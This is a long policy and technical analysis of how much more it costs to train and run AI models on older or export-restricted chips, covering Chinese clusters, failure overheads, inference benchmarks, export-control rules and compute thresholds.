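Independent measurements of the Sugon 8000 are hard to find. Soon after it opened, Xataka's *China acaba de reunir 100.000 aceleradores nacionales en un superclúster* noted that Sugon had not published full specifications or described a job that used every card at once. Global Times' *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware* (2026) later reported that more than 20 applications run on the full system, but did not name a large training run. Xataka's *Entrenar grandes modelos exige cada vez más hardware* relays a claim that the system gives off as much heat each hour as burning 12 tonnes of coal. At 29.3 gigajoules per tonne,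 that implies a power draw of roughly 98 MW, or about one kilowatt per card, which is reasonable for such hardware. The same article says that the system handles more than 6,000 tasks at a time, so the average task uses about 17 cards. In daily use, the Sugon 8000 is a shared computing centre, and its size is little evidence that 100,000 of its cards can train one model.

Outside evidence is better for a Huawei site at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that the site's Ascend 910B and 910C chips perform 1.6×10^20 8-bit operations per second and draw 170 MW. The reference run needs almost exactly that speed. If the three working buildings could act as one cluster at 40% utilisation, they could finish the run in about 90 days using 8-bit arithmetic, or about six months using 16-bit.

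Floor space does not seem to limit the site. Epoch AI assumes only 76% of the rack capacity is in use, based on a reported figure for the area. Construction takes much longer than filling the racks. Buildings there have needed about two years from the first work on the shell to full operation. A developer whose chips need several more buildings may therefore lose years as well as money, unless suitable halls already exist. Horinger has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

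### Splitting one training run across many chips

Engineers first divide a training run among groups of chips that each hold a full copy of the model and exchange weight updates after every batch. The number of groups cannot exceed the number of examples in a batch, and beyond a certain batch size, adding more examples barely improves each update.

Once each text sequence in a batch has its own group of chips, additional chips have to join existing groups and split the model itself. With a batch of 2,048 sequences, each group in the B300 cluster would have about 18 chips, spread over two or three servers. Each group would have 39 chips in the H200 cluster, 251 in the A100 cluster and 630 in the V100 cluster, where a single group would occupy 79 servers.

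Chips within a group exchange data far more often than separate groups do. If each chip holds part of every layer of the model, the chips combine partial results several times per layer. If each chip holds a few complete layers, the chips pass intermediate results along in sequence, and some stand idle at the start and end of each batch. Links inside a server are much faster than links between servers, so a group that fits into two or three servers wastes less time than one spread over 79.

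The time for one batch has two parts:

batch time = arithmetic ÷ combined speed + communication time that does not overlap with arithmetic

Two clusters whose chips have the same combined speed spend the same time on arithmetic, but the one with more chips usually spends more time on communication. If communication takes 10% of the time on B300s and four times as long on A100s, a batch takes 1.3 times as long on the A100s, and utilisation falls from 40% to about 31%. Doubling the number of chips at best halves the arithmetic time, so the benefit shrinks as communication takes up more of the total.

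Utilisation in real runs can be well below BLOOM's 48%. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, according to OKDIARIO. For a run of about 3×10^24 FLOP, that is 300 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 30% of the H800's peak in 16-bit formats but only 15% in FP8. The reference run's 40% may therefore be optimistic for FP8 training. At 15%, every cluster would need 2.7 times as many chips to meet the same deadline.

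Huawei itself projects that larger systems will train less efficiently. Xu expects the Atlas 960 to have 3.75 times the peak FP8 speed of its predecessor, the Atlas 950, with almost twice as many processors, but to train only 3.2 times as fast. That implies training can use a 14% smaller share of peak speed. These are design targets, which a real system may miss.

Nvidia has published a much steeper fall in utilisation for the H200, whose fast internal links connect only eight chips. IFP reports that spreading work over 64 chips with poor networking cut utilisation by a factor of 3.5. But that test ran inference on a model that needs chips to exchange data very frequently, and IFP says most training jobs do not need such large groups of tightly linked chips.

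#### The cost of another network layer

The network can also become more expensive per chip. Large clusters use layers of switches, and IFP notes that costs jump whenever a cluster needs another layer. In a common design called a fat tree, which gives every chip full bandwidth to every other, the maximum size is:

chips connected = 2 × (ports per switch ÷ 2)^layers

With 64-port switches, three layers can connect 65,536 chips and four layers about 2.1 million. The 36,000 B300s need three layers, and the other clusters need four. The fourth layer raises switches per chip by 40% and links per chip by a third. If the whole network cost per chip rose by the same proportions, the cost penalty would increase from 1.5 to 1.6 for the H200, from 6.1 to about 7 for the A100 and from 10 to about 12.5 for the V100. With 128-port switches, three layers can connect 524,288 chips, just enough for the A100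 cluster to avoid a fourth layer.

Four-layer networks already exist in China. Dongarra (2026) describes one in LineShine, a supercomputer built from ordinary processors, with more than 22,000 nodes in about 90 cabinets.

Physical distance adds to the difficulty. According to Xu, copper cables can connect at most two cabinets, and ordinary optical cables reach further but fail more often. Huawei says it has made optical links 100 times as reliable, with a range of over 200 metres and a delay of 2.1 microseconds between processors. It uses a fifth of the Atlas 950's cabinets for communications.

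Spreading a run over distant sites is harder still. Pengcheng Laboratory, a Chinese state research institute, is building a direct optical link of about 1,000 kilometres between Shenzhen and Guizhou, according to HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用*. Light takes about five milliseconds to travel that far through fibre, more than 2,000 times the delay Huawei reports for its SuperPoD. Engineers would have to keep each group of chips at one site and send only the combined weight updates over the long link.

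### Failures and checkpoints

A chip lasts four to seven years on average at the failure rate that BLOOM's developers recorded. Dividing that lifetime by the number of chips in a cluster gives the cluster's average time between failures.

After each failure, developers load the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training, and repeat whatever work came after it. Frequent checkpoints take up time, while infrequent ones mean more work to repeat. If failures occur at random and each one stops the whole cluster, a run takes longer by this factor:

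slowdown = (M ÷ t) × e^(r ÷ M) × (e^((t + s) ÷ M) − 1)

*M* is the average time between failures, *t* the working time between checkpoints, *s* the time to save a checkpoint and *r* the time to restart. The table uses the best value of *t* for each cluster. With slow recovery, saving takes 30 seconds and restarting takes five minutes. With fast recovery, saving takes two seconds and restarting takes 30 seconds. These times are illustrative assumptions. The failure rate is the lower of BLOOM's two failure rates.

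| Chip | Time between failures | Slowdown with slow recovery | Slowdown with fast recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 107 minutes | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| H200 | 48 minutes | 1.28 | 1.05 |
| A100 | 7.5 minutes | 2.9 | 1.18 |
| V100 | 3 minutes | 10 | 1.38 |

Failures barely affect the comparison between the H200 and the B300, but for the oldest chips they can matter more than the price of the hardware. With slow recovery, the A100's penalty rises from 6.1 to about 15 and the V100's from 10 to nearly 90. With fast recovery, the penalties rise to only 7 and 13.

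Slow recovery also limits how fast a run can finish, however many chips the developer buys. Past about 600,000 chips, each additional chip causes failures that waste more computing time than the chip adds. A cluster of that size would do the same amount of work as 181,000 chips that never failed, so the reference run would take at least 255 days on A100s and 640 days on V100s. With fast recovery, adding chips keeps helping up to about six million, far more than either cluster needs.

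With good engineering, a real cluster can avoid the worst of these figures. Operators can keep spare servers running and let the other groups continue while one group recovers. Xu says that the new Huawei systems detect a broken optical path and switch to another within about 100 nanoseconds, without disrupting the software. Developers with the newest chips have the same incentive to solve this problem. If current trends continue, the leading cluster in 2030 will have two million chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

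Huawei's unreliable software can add to these failures. IFP says that DeepSeek, which owned Nvidia chips, failed to complete a training run because the Chinese government pressured it to use Huawei hardware. IFP gives no failure rate, so the calculation cannot include this case.

### Fewer chips and a longer run

A developer can avoid many of these problems by using fewer chips for longer. The smaller cluster needs less power and floor space and fails less often. Developers already use this option. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI estimate that since 2018 frontier training runs have become about 1.5 times as long each year, while the number of chips per cluster has grown 1.7-fold.

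Because chips and training methods keep improving, a developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date can either start early with today's technology or start later with better technology but less time to train. If technology improves at a continuous rate *r* per year, the useful work from a run of *T* years ending on that date is proportional to T × e^(−rT). This is greatest when T = 1 ÷ r, so faster progress favors shorter runs.

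Speed per dollar for Nvidia's chips has risen by about 41% a year, a continuous rate of 0.34. If better methods also cut the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, adding 1.10 to that rate, the best length for a run is about eight months. A developer who cannot buy newer chips gains nothing by waiting for them, so only the improvement in methods counts and the best length rises to 11 months. Export controls therefore give a Chinese developer a reason to accept longer runs than an American competitor would. In practice, developers may stop much sooner to release a model before their rivals do, or to free the chips for other work.

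If the developer planned the reference run for 330 days instead of 90, it would need about 140,000 A100s rather than 514,000. They would draw 114 MW and fill about 27,000 square metres. Failures would occur every 28 minutes. With slow recovery, they would lengthen the run by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.9, to about 16 months. With fast recovery, the run would take about a year.

Chinese developers have faced training schedules this long. HK01, relaying state television, quoted a China Telecom official as saying that a new cluster of 10,000 Chinese cards would cut the time to train a model with a trillion weights from a year to about six months.

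## Running trained models on older chips

The cost penalties calculated so far apply to training, which keeps a chip's arithmetic circuits busy for most of the run. Running a finished model, called inference, depends more on memory, which has improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed. Older chips are therefore often better value for inference than for training, although the difference depends heavily on the model and on how fast users want their answers.

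### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Arithmetic speed limits the prefill stage, in which the chip processes the user's prompt, so the penalty for using an older chip is about the same as in training. The chip also saves intermediate results for each token in the key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them.

In the decode stage, which produces the answer, the chip has to read both the weights and the user's whole KV cache from memory for every token. Operators reduce the cost by serving many users in one batch, since the chip then reads each weight once for all of them. The time for one step is roughly the larger of two values:

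step time = larger of (data read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (arithmetic ÷ computing speed)

A weight stored in 8 bits takes up one byte and needs two operations per user, a multiplication and an addition. Leaving out the KV cache, the two values are equal when:

users per batch = computing speed ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

IFP's server figures imply that a B300 must serve about 280 users at once, and an H200 about 210, to use its full arithmetic speed. For an A100 the number is about 80, based on the dense speed in Nvidia's datasheet instead of IFP's figure, which is twice as high. In smaller batches, memory bandwidth limits the speed and the arithmetic circuits are idle part of the time. Somala's article *Ban the H20*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, puts typical utilisation at about 10% when a chip generates text, compared with 30% to 50% in training.

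Operators cannot make batches as large as they like. Requests arrive at unpredictable times, and users don't want to wait while a batch fills up. Each user's KV cache also takes up memory, and the chip must read each cache separately. In a long conversation the cache can become larger than the weights, so this kind of work remains limited by memory.

A model's design can change how older chips compare with newer ones. The Chinese developer DeepSeek compresses the KV cache with a technique called multi-head latent attention, which Somala says shrinks it by more than 90%. More users then fit into a batch, so every chip produces more tokens. But short and medium-length conversations become limited by how fast the chip does arithmetic, which favours newer chips.

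### Bandwidth per dollar

Dividing a server's memory bandwidth by its rent gives a simple measure of its value for decoding. The table uses IFP's figures for eight-chip servers, except for the V100's bandwidth. The last column is the B300's bandwidth per dollar divided by that of the server in each row.

| Server | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Rent per hour | Bandwidth for $1 an hour (TB/s) | Decoding penalty |
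|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 64 | $41.24 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| B200 | 64 | $35.40 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| H200 | 38.4 | $22.58 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| A100 | 16 | $11.00 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| V100 | 7.2 | $3.76 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

IFP lists 9 TB/s for the V100 server, which would give 2.4 TB/s per dollar and a penalty of 0.6. But Nvidia rates the standard V100 at 900 GB/s, or 7.2 TB/s for eight chips. Only the later V100S is fast enough to match IFP's figure.

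Even at the lower bandwidth, the V100 is the cheapest server in the table, although it is eight years older than the B300 and costs several times as much to use for training. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the ratio of FP16 speed to memory bandwidth in Nvidia's data-centre chips grew 32.5% a year, doubling about every two and a half years. A buyer of the newest chip therefore pays for a lot of computing capacity that decoding doesn't use.

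A real request includes both stages, reading the prompt and writing the answer. If a B300 would spend half its time on each, the penalty on rent alone would be 1.1 for the H200, 2.5 for the A100 and 2.0 for the V100. An operator can also run the two stages on different machines, which *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes as standard practice at the leading AI companies. A company with both new and old chips could use the new ones to read prompts and the old ones to write answers.

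### What bandwidth per dollar leaves out

A chip can quickly read only what fits in its memory. A model with one trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1,000 GB, and the table shows how many chips that requires.

| Chip | Memory per chip (GB) | Chips to hold the weights | Eight-chip servers | Memory left for KV caches (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 270 | 4 | 1 | 1,160 |
| H200 | 141 | 8 | 1 | 128 |
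| A100 | 80 | 13 | 2 | 280 |
| V100, larger version | 32 | 32 | 4 | 24 |
| V100, smaller version | 16 | 63 | 8 | 24 |

Four servers of the larger V100s would have almost no memory left for users' requests, so an operator would need at least five. At IFP's rental prices, five V100 servers cost $18.80 an hour, less than half the price of one B300 server. Memory on old chips is therefore cheap enough, and the difficulty is splitting one model across 40 of them.

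Chips that share a model must exchange partial results in every layer for every token. According to Patel and colleagues, the newest chips can send 900 GB/s to each other over Nvidia's fast internal links, but typically only 50 to 100 GB/s between servers. A trillion-weight model can run on B300s without using the slower links, but on V100s it needs them constantly.

Fast links between chips can also make a new chip perform better than its own specifications suggest. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for each token. If one copy of such a model is split across many chips, each chip has fewer weights to read, but the chips must constantly send tokens to whichever chips hold the right experts.

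Patel and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing B200s in eight-chip servers with GB200s, which are similar chips in racks of 72. When each user received 60 tokens per second, a GB200 produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200. At 130 tokens per second the advantage almost disappeared, because the batches were small enough for one server to handle.

Power is a smaller problem for running models on older chips than for training them. By IFP's maximum power figures, a B300 uses 0.24 kW per TB/s of bandwidth, an H200 0.27, an A100 0.41 and a V100 0.49. The V100 needs about twice the B300's power for the same bandwidth, but more than eight times its power for the same training speed.

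The cost of running a model on any chip depends on how fast it responds to each user. Processing requests in smaller batches gives each user faster answers but divides the cost among fewer people. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) describes, raising the speed from 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut each chip's total output from 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

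Bandwidth is a poor guide to the fastest possible response. A B200 server could in theory read the active weights of GLM-5, another Chinese model, about 3,000 times a second. With ordinary software and long prompts, the fastest result that SemiAnalysis had recorded by August 2026 was 181 tokens per second, on a GB300 rack. Chips spend most of the time starting and coordinating thousands of small programs and waiting for memory to respond, a delay that has not improved between generations. A new program called TileRT reduces these delays and reached 340 tokens per second on a B200 server, but it could serve only one user at a time.

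### Nvidia's thirtyfold claim

Nvidia has advertised the GB200 as 30 times faster than the H200 at inference. IFP argues that most of the difference comes from the conditions of the comparison, and it divides the claim by three factors:

30 ÷ (2 for number format × 3.5 for the network × 2.5 for price) = 1.7

The factor for number format accounts for Nvidia running the GB200 in FP4 and the H200 in FP8. Running both chips in FP8 halves the GB200's lead. An H200 can also store weights in 4 bits and do the arithmetic in FP8, which halves the data it has to read in the decode stage.

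The network factor comes from the job Nvidia chose, a large mixture-of-experts model that had to answer quickly and ran on as many as 64 chips. In Nvidia's results, the H200's output dropped each time the group of chips grew past a certain size: from 24 to 17 tokens per second beyond 8 chips, from 11.5 to 8.5 beyond 16, and from 5.5 to 3 beyond 32. Multiplying the three ratios gives 0.29, a 3.5-fold loss. IFP removes this loss because Nvidia marketed a switch in 2023 that could connect 256 Hopper chips with fast links.

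At very slow response speeds, the network matters even less. Nvidia's own lead fell from 30 to 5 when each user received only four tokens per second. IFP therefore replaces the 3.5 with 6, which brings the two chips level:

30 ÷ (2 × 6 × 2.5) = 1

Few people would put up with a chatbot that slow, though that speed could be acceptable for overnight work. Industry experts told IFP that a leading mixture-of-experts model normally runs at between 70 and somewhat over 200 tokens per second. They put the penalty at 2.5 to 5 for a large model running at ordinary speeds on H200s in their usual groups of eight.

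That range is more useful than the 1.7, which depends on equipment that is hard to buy. Nvidia now sells the same switch for groups of only eight Hopper chips, and IFP speculates that Nvidia disabled the larger groups in software. A Chinese buyer would have to find a way around this limit. Google did something similar in 2020 by joining two eight-chip A100 servers into one group of 16.

IFP's price factor also looks too high. At the rental prices IFP itself uses, a B300 server costs 1.8 times as much as an H200 server. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* estimates that owning and running a chip in July 2026 costs $1.86 an hour for the GB200 and $1.22 for the H200, a ratio of 1.5. Using that ratio raises IFP's penalty from 1.7 to 2.8, and from parity to 1.6 at slow speeds.

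### What benchmarks found in 2026

SemiAnalysis publishes InferenceX, an open benchmark that calculates each chip's cost per token from its hourly cost and the number of tokens it produces. The penalties below are the older chip's cost per token divided by the newer chip's, at the same response speed.

| Older chip | Newer chip | Model | Number format | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | B200 | Kimi K2.5 family | 4-bit integers on both | 1.0–1.4 |
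| H200 | B300 | Kimi K2.5 family | 4-bit integers on both | 1.2–1.4 |
| H200 | B200 | Kimi K2.5 family | 4-bit integers on the H200, FP4 on the B200 | 2.7–3.0 |
| H100 | GB200 in racks of 72 | DeepSeek R1 | SemiAnalysis' default settings | 7–20 |

The rows with the same format on both chips support IFP's view that the H200 is nearly as good value as Blackwell, and show that bandwidth per dollar can predict real costs well. In SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* (2026), the B200 had 1.67 times the H200's bandwidth and produced 1.7 times as many tokens when users received 26 per second. The B200 cost 1.38 times as much to run, so each token cost about 1.2 times as much on the H200. These tests used prompts eight times as long as the answers. When the two were equally long, SemiAnalysis reports that the H200 was 33% cheaper at one response speed.

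FP4 changes the result because the H200 has no circuits for it. On the B200, switching from 4-bit integers to FP4 cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.5 to 2.7. Part of that gain came from running the model on four B200s instead of eight, so fewer chips had to exchange results. The H200 has less memory, so the model still needed eight of them.

An H200 operator can make up for some of this by offering slower answers. At about 40 cents per million tokens, H200s gave each user 29 tokens per second, while B200s running in FP4 gave about 100. The H200s could not exceed 91 tokens per second per user at any price in this test, while the B200s reached 125.

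Somala estimated that a chip one generation old might deliver 60% to 70% of the newest generation's inference performance. The H200 came close to that, with 59% of the B200's output when both chips used the same number format. It produced only about a quarter of the B200's output when the B200 used FP4, and SemiAnalysis measured it at 40% of the B300's output without FP4.

Large racks make the biggest difference. Patel and colleagues found that Blackwell racks produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as H100s when each user received 40 tokens per second, and 65 times as many at 116 tokens per second. In 2024, SemiAnalysis criticised Nvidia's thirtyfold claim for comparing a worst case with a reasonable one, but it now says that Nvidia promised too little. Bacudo (2026), in *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs*, reported that Nvidia has since used the benchmark in its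 marketing and claims up to 35 times lower cost per token for fast responses.

The cost gap between older and newer chips was still large in July. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* gives costs of $0.59, $1.45 and $2.18 per million tokens on H100s at three rising response speeds, compared with $0.08 to $0.11 on GB200 racks.

There are several reasons not to apply these figures directly to the H200:

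- The H100 has less memory and bandwidth. Nvidia says the H200 can be up to twice as fast at running language models, which would reduce the July penalties to roughly 4 to 10.
- The highest ratios occur at speeds where an H100 can serve very few users. Companies that sell access to DeepSeek R1 typically provide about 35 tokens per second, where the gap is much smaller.
- Nvidia lent SemiAnalysis the machines, and its engineers helped to tune both generations.
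- SemiAnalysis warns that its costs are not directly comparable when only one of the two systems handles prompts and answers on separate machines.

Even with these reservations, IFP's estimate of near parity soon became dated. In December 2025, IFP wrote that AI companies had not yet used Blackwell's FP4 speed at scale. Two months later, Patel and colleagues wrote that all the top labs were running models in FP4 and spreading them across many chips. Newer models may also be designed for larger machines. SemiAnalysis says that Hopper chips struggle even to run Kimi K3, the successor to K2.5.

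The benchmark does not include the A100 or V100, so their low decoding costs are calculated rather than measured. Those calculations are fairly reliable for a model small enough to fit on one server, but for a trillion-weight model on 40 V100s, slow links could easily cancel out the savings from cheap bandwidth.

### The H20

Arithmetic speed can be a poor measure of a chip's value for inference. Nvidia's H20 has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it has more memory (96 GB versus 80 GB) and more memory bandwidth (4.0 TB/s versus 3.4 TB/s). Somala reports that the H20's peak output is 20% higher than the H100's, and that its delay between tokens is 25% shorter in small batches. The higher output is about what one would expect from the extra bandwidth.

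Epoch AI's prices imply that an H20 costs a little under half as much as an H100. FP8 arithmetic therefore costs about three times as much on the H20, but memory bandwidth costs only about 40% as much. How much the cheaper bandwidth helps depends on batch size. With 8-bit weights, arithmetic starts to limit the H20 at about 37 users per batch, compared with about 290 for the H100. Long prompts also take much longer to process on the H20, unless the operator has other chips for that step.

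Just before the US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, IFP argued in a report that the controls had missed this chip because BIS wrote them when inference played little part in developing frontier models. The main threshold, TPP, measures only how fast a chip does arithmetic. BIS did control the fast stacked memory that AI chips use, but only when it was sold separately. A chipmaker could package the same memory with a weak processor and export both.

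IFP proposed that BIS either control all data-centre chips that contain such memory or set a limit on memory bandwidth. The January 2026 policy includes a bandwidth limit, but it lets through the H200, which has more bandwidth than the H20 and almost seven times its arithmetic speed.

The H20 was also better than the Chinese alternatives. Huawei's Ascend 910C reportedly had about 60% of the H100's inference performance, which would be half of the H20's. Despite the H20's slow arithmetic, IFP says that Tencent, one of the chip's largest buyers, may have used it to train a large model called Hunyuan-Large.

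### Inference inside training

Developers now use a lot of inference to build models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Developers also have models write synthetic data, such as worked solutions, and train new models on it. In both cases, producing the text is ordinary inference, so older chips can do part of the work of building a frontier model. IFP and Somala make this argument for restricting the H20, but neither measures how much of a developer's computing goes to inference.

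A rough calculation suggests that inference could take up a large share of the chip time. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per weight, and training on it takes about six, because training also involves calculating how to change each weight. If utilisation is 10% for producing text and 40% for training, the relative chip time per token is 20 for inference (2 ÷ 0.10) and 15 for training (6 ÷ 0.40). Inference then takes up 57% of the chip time even if the developer trains on every attempt. If only one attempt in four is worth training on, the share rises to 84%.

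In rent alone, conventional training costs 3.8 times as much on A100s as on B300s. If a training run on B300s spent 57% of its time producing text, and that part cost only 1.1 times as much on A100s, the whole run would cost 2.3 times as much on A100s. If the share were 84%, it would cost 1.5 times as much. Both figures are too low for large models, because they leave out the cost of splitting the model across A100 servers.

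A developer with only a few new chips could use them to update the weights and use older chips for the attempts at problems. The older chips would not need fast links to the rest of the cluster, because each group can work on its own problems and send back only text and scores. After an update, the developer has to send them the new weights, which takes about 20 seconds for 1,000 GB over a 400-gigabit-per-second link. Scattered data centres that are useless for a conventional training run could therefore contribute. Somala cites a researcher at Alibaba Cloud who said that many of China's supposed 10,000-chip clusters were collections of unconnected chips.

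Slow answers are a bigger obstacle. In SemiAnalysis' test, H200s were cheapest to run at about 17 tokens per second per user. At that speed, an attempt of 100,000 tokens would take about 100 minutes, compared with 17 minutes at 100 tokens per second. The developer must either wait for the slow attempts before each update or train the model on attempts by an outdated version of it. Synthetic data avoids this delay, because a developer can produce it months before the training run that uses it.

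## When a higher cost becomes prohibitive

Older chips add almost nothing to the cost of some inference, but a large training run can cost about ten times as much on V100s as on B300s. Whether such a penalty stops anyone depends on what "prohibitive" means. The word has three senses in this debate:

- The actor cannot pay for the computation.
- The actor could pay, but the result is worth less to it than the computation costs.
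- The actor cannot get enough chips or electricity in time, however much it offers.

A cost penalty excludes only actors whose budgets fall within a certain range. If a computation costs *C* on the newest chips and *k* times as much on older ones, the penalty stops an actor with budget *B* only when:

C ≤ B < k × C

An actor with less than *C* cannot afford the computation on any chip, and one with at least *k* × *C* can pay for it on old chips. The same condition applies if *B* is the value of the result to the actor. For a computation that costs $100 million on B300s, a penalty of 1.5 excludes actors with $100 million to $150 million to spend, and a penalty of 10 excludes those with $100 million to $1 billion.

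### The argument for control through cost

The argument that export controls can prevent an AI project by making it expensive has four premises:

1. The actor has only older chips.
2. The computation costs *k* times as much on those chips.
3. A cost *k* times as high is prohibitive for that actor.
4. The actor has no cheaper way to get the same result.

The conclusion follows if all four are true, but each one can fail.

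Few actors are limited to old chips in practice. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to one million H200-level chips to China, although Nvidia has since stopped shipping them. IFP also assumes in its export scenarios that China smuggles in some Blackwell chips. The November rule on remote access still lets a foreign data centre rent about 200 GB300s to Chinese customers without a licence. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, those chips could do 3×10^24 FLOP in FP8, about as much as DeepSeek-V3's training run. A small group outside China may be able to rent B300s from an ordinary cloud company, avoiding the extra cost of using older chips.

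The penalty also varies too much to be represented by a single value of *k*. For training alone, it ranges from about 1.5 on H200s to as much as 10 on V100s. An argument that relies on a tenfold penalty therefore applies to an actor training on V100s but hardly applies to one with H200s.

### What training costs at the legal thresholds

Several governments have used training-compute thresholds to decide which AI models need extra scrutiny. The table scales the reference run to these thresholds and to ten times the size of the reference run. It uses IFP's 2025 rents, 40% utilisation and a 90-day deadline.

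| Training compute (FLOP) | Rent on B300s | Rent on V100s | V100s needed | Maximum power of the V100 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | $0.08 million | $0.26 million | 260 | 0.1 MW |
| 10^25 | $8 million | $26 million | 26,000 | 11 MW |
| 10^26 | $80 million | $260 million | 260,000 | 110 MW |
| 5×10^26 | $0.4 billion | $1.3 billion | 1.3 million | 560 MW |
| 5×10^27 | $4 billion | $13 billion | 13 million | 5.6 GW |

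The V100 rental prices leave out most of the cost of the network that a very large cluster needs. With IFP's full penalty of 10, the last two runs would cost about $4 billion and $40 billion.

The lowest threshold, 10^23, comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. The order applied it to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, and set a threshold of 10^26 for other models. Developers of models above these thresholds had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also use 10^23, as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

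The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. These rules have applied since August 2025. By then, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* had listed more than 30 models above this threshold.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, most of which BIS has since rescinded, used 10^26 for a different purpose. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes it as the first US rule to place the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. California adopted the same number in 2025 for SB 53, its law on frontier AI developers.

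The two largest runs in the table do not correspond to legal thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so on that trend the largest runs would reach 5×10^27 FLOP around the end of 2026.

Caputo points out a weakness in all such thresholds. Developers increasingly improve results by letting a trained model reason for longer before it answers, and a limit on training compute may not cover the extra computation. A model below the threshold could then be as capable as one above it.

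### Who could pay

The largest AI companies can afford even the V100 prices. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the reference run on rented V100s would cost as much as Anthropic spends in 12 days, and the run of 5×10^27 FLOP would cost as much as it spends in about four months. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

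However, a company restricted to old chips pays the penalty on all its computing, including failed experiments and answers to customers. At a penalty of 1.5, the computing Anthropic buys at a rate of $40 billion a year would cost $60 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers, although some now plan infrastructure that costs far more than their profits. An extra $20 billion a year would still be hard to justify to investors.

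A company restricted to old chips is more likely to find that they aren't worth their cost than to run out of money. A competitor whose computing costs a third as much can set a price at which the restricted company loses money on every answer it sells. Subsidies or a protected home market can remove this problem.

A major state can provide both. In its scenarios for H200 exports, IFP assumes China would offer up to $15 billion in subsidies. At a penalty of 1.5, this would cover the extra cost of computing that an unrestricted buyer could get for $30 billion. At a penalty of 10, it would cover the extra cost of only $1.7 billion worth. The subsidy could cover the extra cost of using H200s across much of an industry, but with V100s it would run out after about four runs the size of the reference run.

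China might also accept a higher cost for results that it considers important to national security. The second sense of prohibitive would then hardly apply, and the state's limits would be its budget and the supply of chips and power. Finishing the run of 5×10^27 FLOP within 90 days would take 13 million V100s, more than three times the number of H100s, H200s and H800s installed worldwide at the end of 2025. They would draw several times as much power as today's largest AI data centres, which Epoch AI says are approaching one gigawatt. Even a state willing to pay $40 billion probably could not do the run on V100s in that time.

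Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of countries can feasibly train frontier models at the leaders' pace, because the cost of staying at the frontier rises by a factor of two to three and a half each year. A state that cannot afford to train a frontier model on B300s is no worse off in this respect when it has to use V100s.

For a small group, the extra cost of using older chips can make a modest project unaffordable. With $100,000, a group could rent enough B300s for 10^23 FLOP but not enough V100s. If it already owned 260 V100s, it could do the same work for about $20,000 in electricity. Frontier training costs far more than such groups can afford on any chip. Belfield (2024) argued in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that rising costs were putting it out of reach of academics, start-ups and almost every company.

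### Chips as only part of the cost

Kumar (2025) argues in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* that advanced chips "simply reduce the cost of AI" and that China can save money in other ways. He says China has considerable cost advantages in engineering, data, software, regulation, energy and infrastructure. If those savings are large enough, a Chinese developer could pay more for computing and still spend no more overall than its American competitors.

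How far this works depends on the share of computing in a developer's total costs. If that share is *c*, and everything else costs *d* times as much as in the United States, then:

total cost compared with an unrestricted competitor = c × k + (1 − c) × d

Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* covers Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), which reproduces the figures, gives compute's share of spending in 2025 as 57% to 70%. Anthropic is at the top of that range, with $6.8 billion of its $9.7 billion spent on compute. If an unrestricted developer spends 70% of its budget on compute, a competitor with a penalty of 1.5 would spend 105% of that developer's total budget on the same amount of compute, before paying for staff or data.

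If the other inputs cost half as much in China, the restricted developer's total cost is 1.2 times its competitor's at a penalty of 1.5, and 2.3 times at a penalty of 3. With the lower compute share of 57%, the totals are 1.1 and 1.9 times the competitor's. Cheaper inputs can therefore offset much of the added cost of using H200s, but only a small part of the added cost of using much older chips.

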